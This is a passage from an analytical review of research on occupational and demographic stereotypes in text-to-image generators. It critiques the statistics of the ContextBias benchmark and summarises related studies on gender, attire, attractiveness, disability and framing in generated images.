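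The measured size of the bias also depended heavily on which model labelled the images. Two vision-language models labelled the same neutral images as showing the stereotypical attribute, the opposite one or neither. They agreed on 77% of the images and chose opposite attributes for only 0.8%. In most disagreements, Qwen3-VL reported an attribute where GPT-5.4 chose "neither". Qwen3-VL therefore found the stereotype in 52.5% of the images and GPT-5.4 in 37.0%. Both found the opposite attribute in about 5% or fewer, so the direction of the bias is reliable here. But if one model labelled portraits and another labelled park scenes, a difference in bias between them could come from the labelling models rather than the scenes.

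### A non-significant difference is not sameness

Alongside this limit, Kolli and colleagues use a chi-squared test, which rejects the assumption of no change only if the data would be surprising under it. With few images, hardly any result is surprising enough. If 21 of 30 chemists wear a coat in portraits and 15 of 30 do in the park, the drop is 20 points, but the p-value is about 0.11. These data are compatible with no change and also with a drop of 40 points.

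In a similar case from the published results, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5's doctors shown in coats varies by 12.3 points across conditions, with a p-value of 0.20. The researchers don't count this cue as invariant because the variation exceeds the five-point limit. But the significance test alone would have passed it, and the test is easier to pass in smaller studies. In a very large study, the same test would reject a cue over a trivial difference, such as a change from 50% to 52% with 5,000 images per scene.

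An equivalence test starts by assuming that two scenes differ, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes that they don't. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest change that would still count as "the same", and the test assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The researcher then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the scenes equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This keeps the risk of a false declaration at about 5%. Small studies tend to fail this test because their confidence intervals are wide, but they would tend to pass if a non-significant difference counted as equivalence.

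For two sets of 30 images at 50% prevalence, the interval extends about 21 points either way, so not even a margin of 20 points would be enough. The table gives the approximate number of images needed in each scene for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the cue truly hasn't changed:

| Prevalence in both scenes | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,700 | 430 |
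| 80% | 1,100 | 270 |
| 95% | 330 | 80 |

A five-point margin suits common cues better than rare ones. Five points is a modest change for a coat that appears half the time, but a cue with a prevalence of 3% could vanish without exceeding the margin. Kolli and colleagues count screens as invariant for cashiers in all four generators. In FLUX.1's images, screens make up about 5% of the labels and vary by 3.7 points, which is most of their prevalence. The researchers' separate test of paraphrases also consists mostly of rare labels. In that test, 93.3% of the associations passed, but the average prevalence was only 1.2%. A margin proportional to prevalence makes more sense for such cues.

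### Images, prompts and roles are all samples

The calculations so far treat every image as independent. A hundred images of a nurse choosing apples in a supermarket give a precise estimate for that prompt, but an auditor wants to generalize to unrelated scenes, and for that purpose the hundred images count as a sample of only one scene.

Suppose a test uses six prompts with ten seeds each, and a fifth of the variation in a cue comes from the prompt and the rest from the seed. Images from the same prompt then tend to be similar in that cue, so statisticians divide the number of images by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 60 images give only about as much information as 21 independent ones. Adding prompts helps much more than adding seeds, because even a thousand more images of the same supermarket don't show how the model depicts laundromats.

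The same applies to roles when the claim is about occupations in general. To get an error margin for their pooled concentration score, Kolli and colleagues recalculated it 1,000 times, each time using 92 roles drawn at random from their list, with repeats allowed. The score's rise from plain to unrelated scenes was between 0.030 and 0.050 in 95% of the draws. This interval accounts for the choice of roles but not the choice of places. Their chi-squared tests of single labels treat the images as independent and account for neither choice.

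The researchers evaluated 96,310 labels, then chose a few to print as examples of persistence. Among that many labels, some will look stable by chance, just as some scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench* looked stereotyped by chance. Regenerating the printed examples with new seeds would show how many remain stable.

### What a sound test would look like

To test whether a model still depicts nurses as women outside the hospital, an auditor would first write down the cue, the margin and the comparison, ideally between related and unrelated scenes. For an expected prevalence of 95% and a margin of five points, the table gives 330 images for each kind of scene. Each set of 330 should cover at least 33 places with ten seeds each, and more places if a pilot shows large differences between them. A claim about occupations in general also needs a broad set of roles, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

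The auditor would label gender from a crop of the face and use the wider picture only to label clothes and objects. Two labelling models would process every image from every scene. People would check a random sample of individual images from each kind of scene, plus extra images of male nurses, because a model that infers gender from occupation would mislabel them. The auditor would report error rates and unknowns separately for each kind of scene.

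The analysis would resample places and roles along with images, and calculate an interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, which is the largest change the auditor was prepared to ignore, the cue is stable. If the whole interval lies outside, the cue has changed by more than that. If the interval crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive until there are more scenes.

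## Which cues stay with an occupation when the scene changes?

ContextBias comes closest to testing which cues stay with an occupation when the scene changes. Kolli and colleagues report results for apparent gender, body type, clothing, tools and several other kinds of cue, and apparent gender is the steadiest.

### Apparent gender

The table shows how often each generator drew the more common gender for six roles, with plain prompts, related scenes and unrelated scenes combined.

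| Role and label | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer, female | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Nurse, female | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Carpenter, male | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Mechanic, male | 99% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Web developer, male | 99% | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| Housekeeper, female | 100% | 95% | 86% | 100% |

Three of the four generators drew only women as dancers, whatever the scene. The share of women among nurses varied by at most five percentage points on any generator, so a nurse in an unrelated place such as a laundromat was still almost always a woman. The share varied more among FLUX.1's mechanics, by eight points, but about nine in ten looked like men even in the condition with the most women. Flight attendants were as consistently female as nurses, while detectives, politicians and comedians were almost always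 men.

Web developers and housekeepers are less consistent. The paper gives no ranges for them, but it gives each label's overall share and chi-squared statistic, which are enough to work out the counts if the groups are as small as the other test statistics suggest. For FLUX.1's web developers, the counts that fit are 6 women in a group of 20 images, 1 in a group of 50 and 1 in a group of 60. The group of 20 is probably the plain portraits, which had the fewest prompts. If so, men make up 70% of the web developers in portraits and 98% of those in scenes.

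The same calculation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 gives 65% men in portraits and 89% in scenes. For FLUX.1's housekeepers, it gives 55% women in portraits and 91% in scenes. Twenty images are too few to estimate the portrait percentages precisely, but FLUX.1's differences are much too large to be due to chance. The stereotype seems stronger in scenes here, so an audit of portraits alone would have underestimated it. Stable Diffusion 3.5's housekeepers show the opposite pattern, since all seven men among them appear in one of the two kinds of scene and none in the portraits.

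The published tables cover gender for only 24 of the 92 roles. These are not a random sample, because the gender label for each one passed the stability rule on at least two generators. Two of the 24 titles, "waitress" and "seamstress", already specify a woman. Doctors, lawyers and teachers are missing, so it is unclear how many of the 92 roles have a stable gender. The tables also have no rows for skin tone, so they don't show whether apparent race is as stable as apparent gender.

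### Labels that almost every role receives

A stable label is informative about an occupation only if other occupations tend to get a different one. For example, between 95% and 99% of dancers are slim, and the same share of athletes are athletic, although Stable Diffusion 3.5's athletes vary by 20 points across conditions. But 95–100% of chief executives, engineers, janitors, carpenters and farmers have an "average" build. This build is a default for people in general, so it reveals little about how the models depict janitors in particular.

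Age is even more uniform. Its pooled concentration score is 0.978 out of 1, so nearly everyone falls into the same age band, whatever their job or surroundings.

Such shared defaults also help to explain why, in unrelated scenes, pooled concentration rises while the average per role falls. The features of people and the objects around them both follow this pattern:

| | Pooled, plain | Pooled, unrelated | Per role, plain | Per role, unrelated |
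|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.457 | 0.499 | 0.757 | 0.721 |
| Objects | 0.251 | 0.309 | 0.694 | 0.654 |

Part of the convergence between roles probably comes from the test's design. All 92 roles share a list of about 50 unrelated places, so a judge and a welder can both be shown in the same supermarket. With a plain prompt, the model is more likely to show the judge with a gavel and the welder with a torch.

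The fall in the per-role average isn't good evidence that stereotypes weakened, either. The unrelated condition mixes several places and activities, which would make poses and objects more varied even if the person always looked the same. Related scenes are just as mixed, so they would be a fairer comparison, but Kolli and colleagues report per-role averages only for plain and unrelated prompts.

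### Do a third of doctors wear coats, or nearly all of them?

The clothing figures look much lower than those for gender, but they follow a suspicious pattern:

| Role and garment | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, coat | 33% | 33% | 31% | 50% |
| Doctor, coat | 31% | 35% | 33% | 50% |
| Farmer, shirt | 32% | 33% | 34% | 50% |
| Politician, shirt | 30% | 32% | 33% | 49% |

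The percentages may be shares of all listed garments, as suggested earlier, rather than shares of people. Doctors' coats level off at about a third on three of the generators and half on Qwen-Image, and farmers' and politicians' shirts level off at the same two values, which fits this reading. If GPT-5-mini lists a coat, a shirt and trousers for every doctor, the coat makes up 33% of the list even though every doctor wears one. If it lists only two garments, the coat makes up 50%.

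The test statistics support the same conclusion. The coat's share among doctors generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 is 35% overall and varies by 12.3 points. With 180 images per role from each generator, a difference of this size can produce a chi-squared value of at most about 3.0, but the published value is 3.22. The test must therefore have counted something more numerous than images. The same generator's figures for surgeons' scrubs have this problem too. This is still an inference, because the paper defines prevalence as a share of images.

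If the inference is right, doctors may be shown wearing the coat almost as consistently as nurses are shown as women. Kolli and colleagues rank garments below gender because garments are less prevalent, but that ranking could result from how the cues were counted.

The stability rule would also be too lenient for clothes. Suppose every doctor wears a coat in the portraits, but one in seven swaps it for a jacket in the park. If each person's list has three garments, the coat's share falls only from 33.3% to 28.6%, which is within the five-point limit. The share can also change when the clothes stay the same. If the park pictures show shoes that the portraits cut off, each list grows to four garments and the coat's share drops to 25%.

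Scrubs are a weaker cue than coats. They make up between 4% and 19% of the labels for surgeons, depending on the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 their share varies by 4.7 points, which is within the five-point limit but more than their overall share of 4%, so they must be nearly absent in at least one condition. Labelling may partly explain the low share, since a vision-language model could describe the same garment as scrubs, a gown or a top.

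### Gloves, aprons and cashiers' screens

The figures for tools and protective items also seem to be shares of a list. GPT-5-mini was told to list the three to five most prominent objects, so an object present in every image would make up 20–33% of the entries. Bakers' aprons account for 31–33% and welders' gloves for 29–32%, close to the maximum. Neither varies by more than 4.4 points on any generator, so nearly every welder probably has gloves in both the supermarket and the workshop. Helmets on construction workers are less consistent, at 17–28%, and vary by 8.5 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

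The link between cashiers and screens is much weaker. Screens make up only 4–6% of the labels, and their share varies by 2.5 to 3.7 points. Kolli and colleagues suggest that persistence depends on how prominent an object is. Another possible reason is that people wear gloves and aprons, whereas a cashier's screen is part of the checkout and wouldn't normally be in a park. Testing objects that people can carry but don't wear, such as a carpenter's hammer, would help separate the two explanations. If persistence depends on prominence, a large hammer should persist as well as a glove does.

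### Expression, accessories and glasses

Facial expression and accessories have low consistency scores across roles, which Kolli and colleagues take as a sign that their method distinguishes persistent cues from context-sensitive ones. But the score divides prevalence by one plus the range, so it is low for any uncommon label, however stable. If a third of people smile, a third look neutral and a third look focused in every scene, each expression scores only about 33, even though nothing changes. Without separate figures for prevalence and range, the low scores don't show that expressions depend on the scene.

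How often librarians are shown with glasses varies more between generators than between scenes. In the tables, 48% of Stable Diffusion XL's librarians wear glasses, compared with 39% of FLUX.1's, 12% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's and 8% of Qwen-Image's. None of the four generators shows a significant difference across scenes. These figures call for some caution because the labels for glasses did poorly in the accuracy check on FLUX.1 images. But the 40-point gap between generators suggests that the librarian with glasses is a stereotype of particular models.

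### Coats and stethoscopes in portraits of doctors

Counting coats image by image avoids the problem with shares. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,000 images from four generators and 1,000 from search engines. Two reviewers checked each image independently. The generated images date from September 2024 and all used prompts of the form "Profile photo of a comprehensive ophthalmologist in North America", across ten subspecialties.

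| | Generated images | Search-engine images |
|---|---|---|
| White coat | 68% | 53% |
| Glasses | 45% | 30% |
| Scrubs | 19% | 21% |
| Stethoscope | 17% | 2% |

The stethoscope is the clearest exaggeration. Eye doctors seldom appear with one in online pictures, so the generators seem to be adding a general symbol of medicine. The 68% figure for coats also makes it less likely that only a third of the doctors in ContextBias wear a coat, although the generators and prompts differ. But these images are portraits, so they show which cues a generator adds to a doctor by default, not whether those cues stay in another scene.

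The doctors' gender was far less uniform than that of the nurses and carpenters in ContextBias. Men made up 54% of the ophthalmologists from Adobe's Firefly and 84% of those from Grok-2. Gender also varied by subspecialty, with women making up 56% of paediatric ophthalmologists and men 83% of vitreoretinal surgeons. *Seeing Is Believing?* tested two other image generators on 30 medical specialties and found that 82% of the doctors depicted were men, compared with 47% in the workforce of England's National Health Service. Neither generator produced any female general practitioners.

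Even the link between nurses and women can depend on the kind of nurse. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* reports that in tests from 2023 and 2024, "nurse taking care of a patient" always produced women, while "a critical care nurse treating a patient" produced a man. The second prompt changes both the job title and the activity, so either could explain the difference. This is also a small example from old models, but it suggests that the stability of "nurse" in ContextBias may not extend to more specific titles, since that benchmark never changes the role's name.

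### Products for women and men

Social associations can affect how generators depict objects even when nobody is in the picture. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five generators for images of eight everyday products, including cars, laptops and teddy bears. Each product had one prompt that named no user and nine that named an age group, gender or ethnicity, such as "car for women, one product only, no people". They generated 20 images per prompt on each model, 8,000 in all, and had GPT-4o label features such as colour and shape. Human checks confirmed 92.3% of a sample of the labels.

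Some results were uniform. FLUX.2 Pro made all 20 laptops for women rose gold, and GPT Image-1 made all 20 teddy bears for Black people chocolate brown. When the prompt mentioned no user, the products looked most like those for middle-aged and white people.

Choi and colleagues report that all 20 images had the same value for an attribute in 852 cases, or 26.6% of combinations. This is a poor estimate of how often stereotypes occur. The percentage implies a total of 3,200 combinations, or eight attributes for each of the 400 pairings of model and prompt, so the count seems to include prompts that named no group and unremarkable features such as a lack of text. "Cup for women" is also a doubtful example, because two models responded with menstrual cups, which is arguably a reasonable reading of the phrase.

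The study changes the user but never the scene, so it can't show whether a woman's laptop would still be rose gold in a café. It does point to a gap in the published ContextBias results, which count the objects that appear with a role but not what those objects look like. A male and a female web developer could both have a laptop in every scene, but in different colours.

### An attractiveness gap that changes little between jobs

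A cue can also stay with a racial group when the occupation changes. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) prompted 27 generators for faces using every combination of 14 racial or national terms, two sexes and eight occupations. They scored the faces with three automated measures of attractiveness. On both of the main measures, every generator produced faces that scored higher on average for prompts for white people than for prompts for Black people.

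The type of job made little difference. On the first measure, the gap was 0.60 points for doctors, lawyers, vets and pharmacists, and 0.63 for cooks, construction workers, nurses and retail workers. On the second measure, which has a different scale, the gaps were 0.70 and 0.79. Each figure is an average over four jobs, so larger differences between individual jobs could still cancel out.

The automated measures may be biased towards white faces, and they correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61 across all three). To check for this bias, Alvero and colleagues applied the same measures to photographs of real people. On the first measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 in photographs and 0.61 in generated images. On the second, it was 0.38 and 0.74. A constant bias in the measures can't explain why the gap is so much larger in generated images, but the measures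 may still respond more strongly to the same polished look on a white face.

Every prompt asked for a person facing the camera with the full face visible, so the study didn't test whether the gap persists across scenes. It did test whether attractive generated faces affect how people judge others. In a simulated hiring task with 570 participants, some saw applications with AI-generated faces and others saw ordinary photographs, and all rated the same 12 real candidates. Those who saw the generated faces put forward 72.5% of these candidates for interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. The researchers picked generated faces that people found especially attractive, so typical output might have a smaller effect.

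## What do the setting and the camera framing change?

Kolli and colleagues found that the scene changes more than the people in the ContextBias images. For example, a nurse pictured in a laundromat is still almost always a woman, though much of the rest of the image changes.

### The scene changes more than the person

Pooled Bias Intensity (BI) was higher for unrelated scenes than for plain prompts, by 0.093 for attributes of the scene and by 0.042 for attributes of people. The table also includes related scenes. Its figures differ slightly from these because they are averages over many random redraws of the roles.

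| Change in pooled BI | Plain to related | Plain to unrelated | Related to unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | −0.033 | +0.091 | +0.124 |
| Camera | −0.095 | −0.008 | +0.087 |
| Objects | +0.005 | +0.057 | +0.053 |
| People | +0.016 | +0.039 | +0.024 |

In the last column, the cleanest comparison, the scene shifts about five times as much as the people.

The scenes of different roles unsurprisingly became more alike, because all roles share the same list of unrelated places. The related places vary by role and include a burning building, a forge, a comedy club and a courtroom. A firefighter's picture is probably tense at a burning building but calm in a bookstore, where a poet's picture is calm too. Scores for mood and weather rose the most of any attribute between plain prompts and unrelated scenes, by 0.176 and 0.157. Much of the shift may have occurred just because the models drew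 the place in the prompt.

Some qualities of the scene stay fairly consistent for a role across conditions. Between 95% and 100% of bakers appear in warm-toned pictures, and this share varies by at most 10 percentage points across conditions on any generator. Pictures of farmers are usually warm too, but with Stable Diffusion 3.5 the share varies by 21 points. The researchers added the same photographic style phrase to every prompt, which may explain some of the warmth.

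The camera results are harder to read. Between plain prompts and unrelated scenes, the camera average hardly moved (−0.003), but it combines three attributes that behaved differently:

| Camera attribute | Change in pooled BI |
|---|---|
| Framing (how much the picture takes in) | +0.120 |
| Perspective (such as eye level or from above) | +0.011 |
| Depth of field (how much is in focus, from near to far) | −0.154 |

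Framing became more uniform, while depth of field became more varied. The camera average fell by 0.078 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 but rose by 0.040 for FLUX.1.

BI doesn't show which label became more common, so these figures can't show whether unrelated scenes produce wider shots. GPT-5-mini also often mislabelled framing in the accuracy check. In the published examples, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image blur the background behind 98% of physicists, with no significant change across conditions. Stable Diffusion XL blurs it behind only 64%, and that share changes significantly, so the added variety in depth of field probably comes from scenes with more of the surroundings in focus.

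Related scenes made the camera work considerably more varied than plain prompts did, while unrelated scenes left its average variety about the same. Comparing only plain prompts with unrelated scenes would therefore also miss the effect of related scenes.

### Activities and places with stereotypes of their own

ContextBias uses deliberately neutral scenes, whereas Girrbach and colleagues studied the associations of everyday situations. They wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, places and objects. The prompts mention "a person" without giving that person a job. They generated 3.2 million images with five models and kept about 2.3 million, discarding those with no people, both men and women, or no recognisable gender.

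They then grouped prompts with similar meanings and calculated the share of women in each group. Women made up about 3% of the people mowing lawns and 88% of those looking after babies. In car-related places, such as garages, the share was 7%. These skews are nearly as strong as those for many occupations, although the prompts contain no information about who the person is.

The exact percentages depend on which prompts the researchers grouped together. Women made up about 3% of the people mowing in the main grouping, but about 15% in a separate subset of household chores. Both figures show a heavy skew towards men, but a claim that relies on the difference between them would be unreliable. Discarding images that show both men and women also leaves out some of the least stereotyped pictures, such as a man and a woman bathing a baby together.

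A scene can therefore strongly affect the apparent gender of an unspecified person, but in ContextBias it hardly changed that of a nurse or a carpenter. The two findings are compatible, because the word "nurse" may affect apparent gender so strongly that the scene makes little difference. Or the scenes in ContextBias may have been too neutral to change anyone's apparent gender much.

### When the role and the setting disagree

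Neither the job nor the activity in the prompt "a nurse mowing the lawn" specifies a gender, so a model without gender associations would draw the same mix of men and women as for any other prompt that doesn't specify gender. In a model that links nurses with women and mowing with men, the two associations conflict.

One simple prediction treats the two associations as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies their odds. With nurses at 99% women and people mowing at 3%, the odds of a woman are

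(99/1) × (3/97) ≈ 3.1,

or about 75% women, provided that "a person" alone gives equal numbers of women and men. By the same rule, a mechanic looking after a baby would be a woman about 7% of the time if mechanics are 1% women.

The prediction is very sensitive to small differences near 100%. If the share of women among nurses were 97% instead of 99%, the predicted share for nurses mowing the lawn would be 50% instead of 75%. Two roles that look equally tied to one gender in portraits could therefore shift by quite different amounts in a strongly gendered setting, and a test with neutral scenes would not show this.

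No published study seems to have tested the conflict directly for gender and occupation. Girrbach and colleagues never put an activity and a job in the same prompt, and Kolli and colleagues filtered out the settings most likely to oppose the role. *TIBET* comes closer, since naming a continent changed the share of men among pharmacists, but a continent is not an activity or a type of place. So the evidence that nurses are still shown as women in unrelated scenes comes from fairly weak tests.

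The existing ContextBias images could be used for a first test. The filter left kitchens, playgrounds, gyms and car parks among the unrelated places, and some of these probably have gender associations. Comparing images of people in kitchens with images of people in car parks would show whether even mild opposition has an effect. Each role appears in only a few unrelated places, so the comparison would have to combine many roles and allow for differences between them.

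A proper test would pair several strongly gendered roles with several strongly gendered activities, and would also generate images of each role and each activity alone. If 99% of nurses mowing lawns were still women, the role would be overriding the activity. A figure near 75% would suggest that the model combines the two, and one near 3% would mean that the persistence found so far depends on scenes with weak gender associations.

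### Disabled doctors and disabled patients

Research on disability has come closer to testing such a conflict. In *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation*, Ertman (2025) used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 to generate 50 images from each of four prompts. Every image for "person with a disability" and "patient with a disability" showed a disabled person. The "person" images showed a wide range of disabilities, while 70% of the "patient" images showed a physical disability.

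For the prompt "doctor with a disability", 92% of the images showed a disabled doctor. Of these doctors, 94% had a physical disability and 6% a sensory one. None had a visible sign of a cognitive, communication, developmental, mental or neurological disability. The prompt without a medical role produced more variety, so the difficulty of showing many of these conditions in a picture can't alone explain the narrower range among doctors.

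The fourth prompt asked for a disabled doctor with a patient who isn't disabled. In 64% of the images the doctor had no disability, and in 70% the patient had one. The model may associate disability with patients strongly enough to override the request. Or it may have attached the disability to the wrong person, a common error in image generation. Reversing the prompt, so that only the patient is disabled, would help distinguish these explanations. If the errors were just as common with the reversed prompt, they could be explained without the medical stereotype.

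Ertman attributes the narrowing to a medical environment, but none of the prompts specifies a place. "Patient" and "doctor" suggest a hospital, but they also give the person a role. The prompt "a person with a disability in a hospital café" would change only the place, and "a teacher with a disability" would show whether a non-medical occupation also narrows the range.

The variety in the plain images also seems to depend on the wording of the prompt. *Disability Representations* (2024) used the prompts "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman" on four models, including DALL·E 3. Every model put the person in a wheelchair in at least 98% of the images. Those images had so little variety that adding a medical context could hardly have reduced it. The difference in wording is the obvious explanation for the two studies' disagreement over DALL·E 3, though OpenAI may also have changed the system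 between them.

Facial expressions varied much more between models than how often they showed a wheelchair. Midjourney made 78% of the disabled men and 78% of the disabled women look sad, while DALL·E 3 made none look sad. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo made 52% of the men look sad but only 9% of the women.

### Does a wider shot change the stereotype?

The ContextBias results show that a new scene can change the framing. Nobody seems to have tested whether the framing in turn changes the stereotype when the role and place are held constant. Some tests of wording compare a headshot template with a workplace template, but this changes the surroundings as well as the framing.

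A close-up can hide cues such as tools, shoes and most of the room, even if the model would have drawn the same person. The word "headshot" might also lead the model to draw a different person, since it suggests actors and company websites.

Cropping can separate the effect of what the viewer can see from the effect of whom the model draws. A researcher would generate full-length pictures of mechanics in a garage, label them, then crop each one to the head and shoulders and label it again. Any change in the labels would come from what the viewer can see. The researcher would then prompt for headshots of mechanics in the same garage and compare them with the crops. Suppose 95% of the mechanics look like men in both the full pictures and the crops, but only 75% do in the prompted headshots. The crops and the headshots show the same amount of each person, so the 20-point drop would come from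 the model drawing different people when prompted for a headshot.

Without such a test, we can't tell whether the place, the activity or a wider shot explains why more of FLUX.1's housekeepers seemed to be women in scenes than in plain portraits.

### Women pose and men work

Researchers have more often studied the reverse question of whether generators frame and pose women and men differently. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) analysed 1,344 images from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, following a preregistered plan. Women's faces took up less of the visible figure than men's, and women smiled more intensely and tilted their heads further to the side. The size of these differences varied significantly between platforms.

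The usual measure of facial prominence divides the height of the head by the height of the visible part of the person, head included. A tight headshot scores close to 1, and a standing adult scores about 0.13. A lower average for women therefore means the pictures show more of their bodies relative to their faces.

That seems to conflict with *Strike a POSE* (2026), which found women framed as a portrait more often than men in all four generators it tested. Both results can be right if many of those portraits are posed pictures that include much of the body. The prompts also differed, as Weinmann and colleagues asked for a "person", a "competent person" or a "warm person", whereas *Strike a POSE* looked at occupations.

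The main finding of *Strike a POSE* is that women were less often shown carrying out a task or looking down at their work than men were, and more often shown idle or posing. Men had the tools of the job, such as the hose, mop, gavel or controls, and more watches and glasses. In images from PixArt-Σ, one of the four generators, the man was the one doing the work in 18 of 20 occupations.

This makes the earlier results on tools harder to interpret. ContextBias counts gloves and aprons for each role without separating women from men, so a cue that persists for welders overall might be much rarer among the few women welders. Framing may also produce part of the gap, because a portrait can leave out the hands and anything they hold. Comparing only full-length images would show how much of the gap remains.

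All four generators shared the overall pattern, but they differed on which occupations showed it most. The correlation between two generators' rankings of occupations ranged from 0.04, practically none, to 0.45. A finding about one model's images of female judges is therefore weak evidence about another's.

The evidence on smiling is more consistent. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, generated four images for each of 85 occupations with DALL·E 3 and Ideogram in spring 2024, and analysed the 602 that were usable. Women smiled in 72.9% of their images and men in 29.5% of theirs. Part of that gap could come from the jobs, since nurses and receptionists might smile more than miners whatever their gender. The researchers therefore also looked only at occupations in which women make up more than 60% of Finland's workforce:

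| Share smiling | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ideogram, all occupations | 74.5% | 33.3% |
| Ideogram, female-dominated occupations | 82.4% | 50.0% |
| DALL·E 3, all occupations | 66.7% | 27.6% |
| DALL·E 3, female-dominated occupations | 72.2% | 40.0% |

The gap shrinks from about 40 points to 32 on both generators, so the type of job explains only a small part of it. The Ideogram comparison has 26 men, so its 50% figure is rather uncertain.

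Portraits from an earlier study show the same difference. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) generated about 8,000 images with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, using the prompt "A portrait of" followed by an occupation. A face-analysis program rated the women as younger and happier than the men, and the men as more neutral and angrier. Leppälampi and colleagues didn't ask for portraits and still found that women smiled more, so the difference doesn't seem to depend on portrait prompts. However, the two studies used different generators, and neither varied the framing.

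Framing could distort comparisons of apparent age. Leppälampi and colleagues found wrinkles or grey hair on 15.6% of women and 29.8% of men. Wrinkles are hard to see on a small face, so if women's faces are smaller in the frame, some of the gap could be an artefact. But the gap is wider for grey hair, which is visible from further away. Only 4 of the 192 women had any, compared with 88 of the 410 men.

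Leppälampi and colleagues also compared where women and men looked and found no clear difference, whereas *Strike a POSE* found that women look down at their work less often. Image selection may partly explain this, because Leppälampi and colleagues discarded pictures that didn't show the worker's face, including some taken from an unsuitable angle. Someone bent over a machine is more likely to be excluded this way than someone smiling at the camera, so the remaining images may understate any difference. The researchers did find a difference in expression, with men looking focused about twice as often as women in images from both generators.

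### What viewers read from the background

These details matter partly because viewers use them to interpret the person. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged smiling faces to be less dominant than unsmiling ones. For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), Barve, Mao and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the US about pictures of nationalities, occupations and personal qualities. Participants described or sketched what they expected from a prompt, then saw images from three generators without knowing that AI had made them.

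Participants paid close attention to backgrounds, poses, expressions and clothing, but seldom mentioned gender or ethnicity when describing what they expected. For a French person, one participant imagined narrow streets, balconies and a small café, perhaps with the Eiffel Tower. Another imagined a manager at a computer or in a meeting. The generated images included similar details, often showing Bangladeshi people in markets or rural areas and French people in coffee shops or bakeries. An audit that records only apparent gender and skin tone would miss this difference in settings.

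Changing the background can also make an image look less stereotyped while the person stays the same. When Barve and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to reduce stereotypes, the musician appeared at a public concert instead of in a studio but was still a Black man with a guitar. The dietitians appeared in public-facing settings but still all looked like women.

The interviews are better evidence of what viewers notice than of how backgrounds affect their beliefs. Fifteen of the 17 participants were under 35, and many remarks about settings describe expectations they had before seeing any image. To measure the effect of a background, researchers would need to show the same generated person in different places, with each viewer seeing only one version, and compare the viewers' judgements.

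Composition can matter to viewers even when it doesn't change the labels an audit assigns. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people with various disabilities assessed generated images. The images often showed wheelchair users who looked sad or lonely, and the equipment was sometimes more visible than the person using it. An audit that counts wheelchairs would give such an image the same label as a close portrait of a wheelchair user.

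## Do stereotypes survive a rewording of the prompt?

Stereotypes mostly survive when words in the prompt are replaced with near-synonyms, but on some models changing a single adjective can make a profession shown as mostly female appear mostly male. Kolli and colleagues report that 93.3% of the associations in ContextBias are stable under rewording, and Girrbach and colleagues found no overall shift in gender when they replaced "a person" with "someone" or "a colleague". But in *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025), changing one adjective raised the share of men in FLUX.1-dev's images of surgeons from 5% to 67%.

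The studies conflict mostly because they changed prompts in different ways and averaged their results differently. "Someone" means nearly the same as "a person", whereas "beautiful" and "corporate" have social associations of their own. An average over thousands of prompts can also hide large shifts in individual roles, and a role that is already shown as 100% male cannot become more male.

### Rare labels can hardly fail the test

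To test whether associations survive rewording, Kolli and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare each label's frequency under one version of a prompt with its frequency under the others. An association passed if the p-value was above 0.05. Some versions paraphrase the prompt, but others replace one place or activity with another, so the 93.3% doesn't measure robustness to rewording alone.

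Most of the associations are also rare, with an average prevalence of 1.2% in the plain prompts. A label that rare would appear an average of 0.36 times in the 30 plain images per role and generator. If a label appears in one of the 30, the p-value can't fall below about 0.15, so the label passes no matter how much the wordings differ. A non-significant result is weak evidence of sameness in any case, and the test often can't produce a significant one here.

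The p-values point to the same problem. If rewording had no effect and the test had enough data, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. They actually average 0.72, which is typical of tests on very small counts.

| Type of label | Average prevalence | Share that passed | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3% | 95.0% | 0.73 |
| People | 1.8% | 92.1% | 0.71 |
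| Camera | 23.5% | 64.9% | 0.37 |
| All | 1.2% | 93.3% | 0.72 |

Kolli and colleagues conclude from the camera figures that rewording affects framing more than it affects the person. That may be true, but camera labels are also the only ones common enough for the test to detect changes easily. Common labels for people, such as apparent gender, might fail just as often, but rare labels far outnumber them, so the average would change little. A separate pass rate for labels with a prevalence above, say, 20% would show whether these labels fail as often.

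The gender figures from the same benchmark are better evidence. Women make up 99% of the nurses on each of the four generators, with all wordings, places and activities combined. That leaves only one or two men per generator, so every ten-image prompt must have produced at least eight women. For a role this one-sided, neutral paraphrases make almost no difference.

### "Someone", "a friend" and "a colleague"

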